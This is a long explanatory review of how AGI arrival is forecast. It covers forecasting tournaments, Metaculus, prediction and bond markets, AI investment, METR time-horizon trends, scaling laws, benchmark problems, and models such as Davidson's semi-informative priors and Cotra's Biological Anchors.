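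One explanation is that four months of online discussion among strangers was not a serious enough attempt, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a more focused task. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a collaboration between 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

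Most of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how often the world changes radically, rather than from one group having missed an argument or a piece of news. Few events in the next several years would test those assumptions. Accuracy has not settled the disagreement either, since the two groups did about equally well on the tournament's near-term questions and both underestimated AI progress. Averaging their forecasts would produce a figure that represents neither group's view.

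LEAP's superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates for AGI than its experts do. This does not show that the gap between the two groups in the earlier tournament has closed, because the participants and questions are different. The tournament's largest disagreements were about extinction, which LEAP's AGI question does not cover.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a record of accuracy without staking money. On a question about a date, each member enters a probability distribution, and the site combines these into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Members can update whenever they like, so the combined forecast can change within hours of news. However, many old entries come from people who have not looked at the question recently.

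Journalists often quote two Metaculus questions. The easier one is when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI system, which Metaculus (2023) defines as a single system that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that was required for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It must also score at least 90 per cent on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

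The other question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets harder tests, which again a single system must pass:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask the machine
- assembling a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or its equivalent, from written instructions
- an average of 90 per cent on a large collection of exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject
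- 90 per cent on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

On 15 March 2026, the median forecast for the question, which Barnett (2020) wrote, was September 2032, from about 1,800 forecasters. In October 2025, the question's page also showed a median forecast of August 2027 for weakly general AI.

These criteria are concrete, but satisfying them might not matter much. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mainly objects that the harder definition is too demanding in some ways and not demanding enough in others. Clumsy robots could delay "AGI" for years under this definition, even if AI had already taken over scientific research. The definition also omits the ability to complete long projects, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review adds that Metaculus seems to attract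 people who are unusually interested in AI.

In 2020 the crowd's median forecast on this question was about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25 per cent chance by 2029, although both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

Other groups have answered the same question, so their forecasts can be compared with the definition held fixed. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and much more interest in AI, gave about 28 per cent by 2030. Although both groups were proven forecasters answering a precisely worded question, their dates were more than a decade apart. Some of the difference must come from the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own dates had been later in 2022. Selection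 could explain some of the rest, since people who choose to study AI closely may already have expected it to matter.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the chance is 70 per cent should be willing to buy at 60 cents, and such purchases push the price up. The price therefore serves as a rough estimate of the probability. Traders who are confident or well funded have more influence on the price, but those who are often wrong lose money and some of that influence.

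Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows how this works on a nearer-term question about AI. At one point the market's estimate was a 66 per cent chance that the company would be worth between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion when it went public. A "yes" share cost 68.3 cents and a "no" share 37.3 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.056 for a certain payment of $1, so a trader whose own estimate was between about 63 and 68 per cent had no reason to buy either. Traders had exchanged only about $320,000 across all the valuations.

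Questions about AGI have a worse problem, because traders may have to wait decades for a payout. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050, and a trader is sure that the true probability is 60 per cent. The expected profit is 20 per cent, but over 24 years that is less than 0.8 per cent a year, and a savings account might pay more. The trader therefore has little reason to correct the price, and it can stay wrong. A platform could pay interest on traders' deposits, but they would still have to trust it to exist in 2050 and to judge the outcome fairly. They might also doubt that their winnings would be of much use after AGI, which could make everyone rich or kill everyone.

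For these reasons most AGI markets are small or use play money. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market, copies the Metaculus criteria and has shown a mean arrival date of 2036. This date is not directly comparable with the Metaculus median, because a small chance of a very late arrival would make the mean later than the median even if the two groups' forecasts were identical.

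Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that people game the resolution criteria. AI forecasting systems may remove the shortage of forecasts, since they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions and can answer as many as anyone asks. Researchers still have to find out how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts.

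### What interest rates imply

Bond markets involve far more money than prediction markets, and bond traders do not have to wait until 2050 to profit, because they can sell as soon as others share their view. No traded bond pays out on AGI, but if investors expected AGI to make the economy grow much faster, that should affect the interest they demand.

A standard model in economics gives the relationship as

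r = ρ + θg

where *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience, the preference for having something now over having it later. The term θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is today. They would rather borrow and spend some of their future wealth now. Lenders become scarce, borrowers multiply, and the interest rate rises until the two balance.

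With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent. If expected growth rises to 10 per cent, the rate rises to 11 per cent, and an existing bond that promises a single payment of $100 in 30 years falls in value from about $41 to about $4.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. They argued that the prospect of disaster should also raise real rates. If people think there is a 2 per cent chance each year that AI will kill everyone, saving becomes less attractive and the formula gives a real rate 2 percentage points higher. Real rates should therefore be high whether people expect transformative AI to go well or catastrophically. Since long-term real rates were low in early 2023, they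 concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. Anyone who disagreed could make money by betting that rates would rise. In later work on inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts across countries, they found that real rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

The argument is much stronger against near-certainty than against a moderate probability. Suppose growth might stay at 2 per cent for ten years and then jump to 10 per cent for the next twenty. If investors were sure of this, the 30-year rate in the example would be 8.3 per cent. If they gave it a 20 per cent chance and otherwise expected growth of 2 per cent throughout, the rate would be only about 3.6 per cent, and at a 50 per cent chance it would still be only about 4.7 per cent. The increase is small because a bond is worth most to its owner in the future where they are relatively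 poor, so the slow-growth possibility has much more influence on the price. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a movement of half a percentage point.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used US bond yields to test whether major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 changed investors' expectations. Long-term yields should have risen if the releases led investors to expect transformative AI sooner. On average, they fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the authors' simple model, this means that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

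However, a release is news only to the extent that it differs from what investors expected, so a good model that fell short of the rumours should lower expectations. There were also few major releases in the two years, and bond yields respond to much other news. The result is therefore better evidence that investors did not react with alarm or euphoria than of what they believe about AGI.

The formula itself may also be unreliable when AI causes the growth. It treats the population as one average consumer, but if workers expect AI to take their jobs while the owners of AI companies become rich, many people will save more, which pushes interest rates down. AI might also create new goods so desirable, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, that an extra dollar remains valuable to people who are already rich. In either case, investors could expect AGI soon while real rates stayed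 low.

Investors could also expect AGI without expecting much growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which Halperin co-authored, found that experts disagreed about AI's effect on the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress mattered less. A low real rate might therefore mean that investors think AGI is far away, or that they think it is near but will change less than its developers say.

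### What investment in AI reveals

Companies are spending enormous sums on AI, which might seem to contradict the bond market. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the middle of the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

A company's spending on AI is more credible than its public statements, because it loses the money if it is wrong about demand. These companies have also seen their own unreleased models and their customers' orders. But much of the money goes on chips that will be out of date within a few years, so it has to earn a return quickly. The spending is therefore good evidence that executives expect strong demand for AI in the near future, but weak evidence about whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2045.

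A company can justify even a very large investment without a high probability of AGI. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres might be certain of earning $120 billion from ordinary products such as coding assistants, or it might expect a 5 per cent chance of earning $2.4 trillion from AGI and a 95 per cent chance of earning nothing. The expected revenue is the same in both cases, and an outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell which the company believes. Another company might doubt both forecasts and spend anyway, for fear of being left behind by its competitors.

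The measured size of the boom also depends on which spending is counted. Murphy and colleagues asked for forecasts of global private investment in AI, and the median expert expected it to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030. But the data series they used covers only certain private deals. It can miss most of what a company such as Google would spend, because it can leave out research inside large companies, spending by publicly traded firms and the construction of data centres.

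In LEAP's survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, but gave a 25 per cent chance that it would be $13 million or less in 2026. Such valuations are also hard to interpret as forecasts of AGI, because a share price reflects the profits that owners expect to keep. Fierce competition could keep AI companies' profits small even if AGI arrived, and a company that securely dominated the market for office software could be worth trillions without AGI.

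The spending can also distort the evidence from bonds. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which pushes up real interest rates. If rates rose during a building boom, economists would have to estimate how much of the rise came from this borrowing before treating any of it as a sign that investors expect explosive growth.

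## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements of existing AI systems, rather than from the judgements that surveys, panels and markets collect. A forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, decides what value would count as AGI, and extends the curve to find when it reaches that value.

The value chosen to count as AGI often affects the forecast date more than the data or the shape of the curve does, though most arguments about these forecasts concern the data and the curve. There is also less evidence to guide the choice of that value, because nobody has ever measured an AGI.

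### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person rather than the AI.

The study used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 were software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The other seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

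METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable timings.

Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

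p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. This fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is typical of the real results, in which the gap was four- to sixfold.

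On tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon, a system may always solve some and never solve others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

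The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this rate than in any single horizon. If their tasks suit AI unusually well, every system's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, but the doubling time will barely change.

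### Version 1.1 and the newest measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but recent progress looked faster on the larger suite. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old suite, and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109.

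When METR measured the same AI systems on the new tasks, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as on the progress of AI.

AI systems soon became too capable for even the larger suite to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only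 five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR needs plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to estimate the length at which it fails half the time. When there are too few, the result of one or two tasks can move the estimate by many hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

In November 2026, METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems were weaker on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading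 philosophical arguments. Developers can train an AI on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a research idea is promising.

### How the target changes the date

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, a working month. They chose this target partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month, and partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on any task, when the people are given a month to do it, would exceed humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Their central estimate for reaching the target was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide that reflects only noise in the data. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and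 from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

The same calculation can be repeated with other targets. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a good starting point because it was one of the last systems METR measured before the intervals became very wide. Its horizon was about five hours. Reaching 167 hours requires a roughly 33-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings. That would take 35 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 20 months if each takes four. If the 80 per cent horizon is one fifth as long, a forecaster who requires 80 per cent success must start from one hour, which adds 2.3 doublings.

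| Target on software tasks | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours), 50% success | 5.1 | 35 months (late 2028) | 20 months (mid-2027) |
| One month, 80% success | 7.4 | 52 months (early 2030) | 30 months (mid-2028) |
| One year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 8.6 | 61 months (late 2030) | 35 months (late 2028) |
| One year, 80% success | 11.0 | 77 months (spring 2032) | 44 months (mid-2029) |

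For the easiest target, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 15 months. Switching from the easiest target to the hardest delays it by 42 months at the slower rate and 24 months at the faster one. Requiring higher reliability would delay it further. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the case where an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The 99 per cent horizon would then be 69 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, so reaching a given target at 99 per cent reliability would take about six more doublings. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

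Even the hardest target in the table covers only software work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If AGI must also handle a field where the horizon is 100 times shorter, the forecast lengthens by 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling, assuming the field improves at the same rate.

The forecast also depends on whose working time is the baseline, and METR's timings come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. An AI that can do a contractor's month of work may therefore be able to do only about one to four days of an experienced employee's work. Requiring the AI to do a month of the experienced employee's work would add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to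 the forecast.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, if it could do any task a person could, however long. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who uses this definition must either choose a finite substitute or assume that growth will become faster than exponential.

### Disputes about what the horizon measures

The doubling time has held up well to reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, including attempts in which people failed, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the hardest tasks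 to its strongest people, which has not been tested, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR reports.

However, equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth to date, but their finding weakens the case for extending the line to 167 hours, because difficulty could rise steeply or level off again in the range where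 METR has had very few tasks.

Lewis (2026) raises a more general objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, as a thermometer does for temperature. Whether progress looks exponential, steady or stalled therefore depends on the scale. Forecasters usually extend a straight line, so the choice of scale changes the forecast. If a horizon rises from 2.5 to 5 hours in seven months, a straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches 167 hours in about another 35 months, while a straight line on an ordinary scale takes nearly 38 years. METR has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, since an exponential curve fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line did, but the trend may not stay straight on that scale in future.

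*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about the use of AI for real work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a different index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but METR's own findings also suggest a large gap. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the AI systems it tested did worse on tasks without these advantages.

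Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15 per cent of a company's tasks are impossible or too vague to complete, an AI must succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to complete 80 per cent of all tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon could be very short even if it is highly capable. A constant gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by about five doublings. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Slower growth would be a more serious problem than a constant gap because the delay would keep increasing, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish a long-term rate.

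### Training compute and scaling laws

Forecasters can also extrapolate the inputs to AI systems, usually training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, which found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Such a trend can fit the data closely for years and still depend on spending that cannot continue. At that rate, and without cheaper chips, a training run that cost $1 million would be followed five years later by one that cost about $200 billion. Growth did slow, and in 2024 Epoch AI put it at four to five times a year.

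Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same chips. Forecasters combine growth in training compute with these improvements in a single measure called effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make each calculation three times as useful, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Scaling laws relate compute to performance. While a language model is training, it predicts text, and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. Across many sizes of model, researchers have found that the loss falls along a smooth curve:

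L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated α at about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the loss by 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with predictive value. Developers can use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it, but the law does not predict what loss a model needs to run a company or design an experiment. Forecasters who extrapolate compute must therefore take the AGI threshold from another source, such as an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the choice of source can move the forecast date by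 decades.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual AI tests, called benchmarks, soon become too easy to measure further progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI gives each AI system a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, then adjusts these numbers to fit the known scores as closely as possible. It can compare an old system with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a third system shares benchmarks with each.

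The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's software tasks, but its units have no everyday meaning, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. Five hours of work is easy to picture, but a score on the index does not correspond to any particular job, so it is even harder to say what score would amount to AGI.

The index is still useful for detecting changes of pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the index has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before, which agrees with the shorter doubling times METR found over roughly the same period. The post expected the acceleration to be temporary. Around 2024, developers began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. They could multiply this spending quickly while it was a small share of their budget, but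 once it became a large share, it could grow only about as fast as the budget itself. On this account, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027.

Progress has sped up again, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that scores on AECI, a benchmark measure for Anthropic's models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

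### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

A benchmark score can jump while the underlying ability improves at a constant rate, yet reports of a breakthrough often follow a jump in one score. Suppose a benchmark consists entirely of one-hour tasks, and success follows the logistic curve above with β at 0.86. An AI with a one-second horizon would score less than 0.1 per cent. Multiplying its horizon by 60, to one minute, would raise the score only to about 3 per cent. Multiplying it by 60 again, to one hour, would raise the score to 50 per cent, and a third such increase would raise it to 97 per cent.

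On a logarithmic scale these three improvements are the same size, and at a steady doubling time they take equally long. But the benchmark score alone would show almost no progress, then a sharp rise, then a levelling off. A forecast extrapolated from the first period would be far too late, and one extrapolated from the steepest period would soon predict a score above 100 per cent. This is the main reason to use measures such as the time horizon or the Epoch index, which combine tasks of different difficulty and can keep rising after scores on any one benchmark reach their maximum.

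### What weakens benchmarks as evidence

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release. The few questions that the best systems still get wrong may also be faulty, in which case a higher score would be a bad sign.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. A model that could solve half of a benchmark without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of it, would score 60 per cent. Contamination can make progress look faster than it is, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the answers to old tests. It would have little effect on the trend if it inflated every model's score equally.

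Even an uncontaminated test may have poor validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability people care about. Kwa and colleagues note that test designers often keep the questions that current models get wrong. The next models then seem to improve very quickly from a low starting point, even if people would have found the discarded questions just as hard. Automatic scoring can also miss problems that an employer would notice. METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Scoring can underrate agents too. Metavert describes agents that lost marks for aiming at the score threshold given in their instructions.

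Developers can gain influence over the tests as well. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished to prevent contamination. The next month OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them; earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

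OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence emerged during the dispute that it had done so. Access to the problems could still have helped in other ways, for example by showing OpenAI which kinds of mathematics to train its models on. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have let its version use more computation, so the gap between the two scores is not evidence of cheating. It does show how much a headline score can depend on who runs the test and how.

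Sarma and colleagues recommend remedies for contamination, including new questions every month, tests that a computer generates anew for each use, and secret test sets with strict access controls. They also want the organisations that run the tests to be independent of AI developers. These measures make contamination less likely, but FrontierMath was already secret from the public, so secrecy works only if it applies to developers too. New questions can also disturb the trend if they are harder or easier than the old ones. METR's revised tasks, for example, shortened its estimate of the doubling time.

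Adding longer tasks postpones saturation only briefly. METR published its enlarged suite in January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. Longer tasks also take much more skilled work to time. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one month-long task (167 hours) would take almost 670 hours. Even if everyone who started a month-long task finished it successfully, timing four such tasks would take more hours than all the timed attempts in the original study.

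## Mathematical models of when AGI arrives

Someone who extrapolates a trend still has to decide what value of it counts as AGI. Mathematical models deal with this in different ways. The simplest uses only the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, regardless of what AI can do. Others estimate how much computing power AGI would need. The newest simulate AI research, including the help researchers get from AI.

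### Counting failed attempts

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and they have not succeeded. Tom Davidson worked out what somebody who knew only this should expect in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failed trials, the chance of success within the next *k* is

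P = k / (1/p − 1 + n + k)

where *p* is the chance that someone in 1956 should have given to success in the first year. Davidson's central value for *p* is 1 in 300. By 2026 there had been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI within ten more years is 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent.

The formula extends a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule sets *p* at one half, which would raise the ten-year figure to 12 per cent. But it also implies that the founders of the field should have expected a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year. Davidson instead based *p* on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. This led him to a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a ten-year chance of 0.9 to 5.6 per cent.

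If *p* is 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only to 1 in 370. Anyone who uses this model to argue that AGI is very unlikely soon is therefore relying mostly on a belief about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

The definition of a trial matters much more. Suppose a trial is a fixed amount of research instead of a year, and the field has grown so much that researchers will do as much research in the next ten years as in the previous 70. If *p* stays the same, the chance rises from 2.6 per cent to 70 / (299 + 70 + 70), or 16 per cent. Davidson's own alternatives to calendar years define a trial as a percentage increase in either the total years of work by AI researchers or the compute used for the largest AI systems. In 2021 Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent using calendar years, 8 per cent using researchers' work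 and 15 per cent using compute.

Davidson combined these versions, along with a small chance that AGI is impossible, into an overall estimate of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. The weights came from intuition, and other choices that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent by 2036. One reader of the forum post *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson's report answers a related worry by arguing that the calculation needs only a reasonable spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI will take, and that the trials are a convenient way to generate one. The result is only a starting point, because it leaves out everything people have learned about what AI systems can do, which is far more in 2026 than it was in 2021.

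### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which Open Philanthropy released as a draft in 2020, estimates when someone will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra discussed a demanding threshold for such AI, under which the world economy would double about every two and a half years (roughly 32 per cent growth a year).

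Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so Cotra based several estimates on comparisons with nature. The lowest is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history of the human brain. Between them are estimates for training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. These depend heavily on how long the network must work on a task before it gets feedback, because learning from year-long projects takes much more computation than learning from tasks that last a few seconds. According to Epoch AI, the estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^52 arithmetic operations. Cotra spread 90 per cent of the probability across them and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

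The other half of the model estimates the largest training run that anyone could afford each year. That size grows as chips become cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. The forecast date is the year when the largest affordable run reaches the required size.

For example, suppose AGI requires ten orders of magnitude (10^10 times) more compute than developers can afford today. If effective compute grows by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, or about 13-fold, developers reach the requirement in 8.8 years. If the requirement is a thousand times higher (three more orders of magnitude), reaching it takes only 2.7 years longer. If compute instead grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is a doubling, the same error adds ten years. A forecaster can therefore be very wrong about the brain and still get a reasonable date, provided that compute keeps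 growing quickly.

Cotra's median was around 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concluded that the model's main error was underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra's figures implied 3.6-fold growth a year, but later data from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would take 18 years to close at the first rate and just under ten years at the second.

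Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of this shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task, and that it is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned that the forecast of algorithmic progress had received less attention than any other part of the model.

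*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) revised the report's forecast to a 15 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The reasons included a less demanding threshold for transformative AI, a greater chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* pointed out that none of the changes was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so Cotra's date became more accurate even though Cotra had not directly corrected the largest error.

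Early critics mostly objected to other parts of the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, did not trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, though he was right that Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human brain with a task length of hours to days barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.

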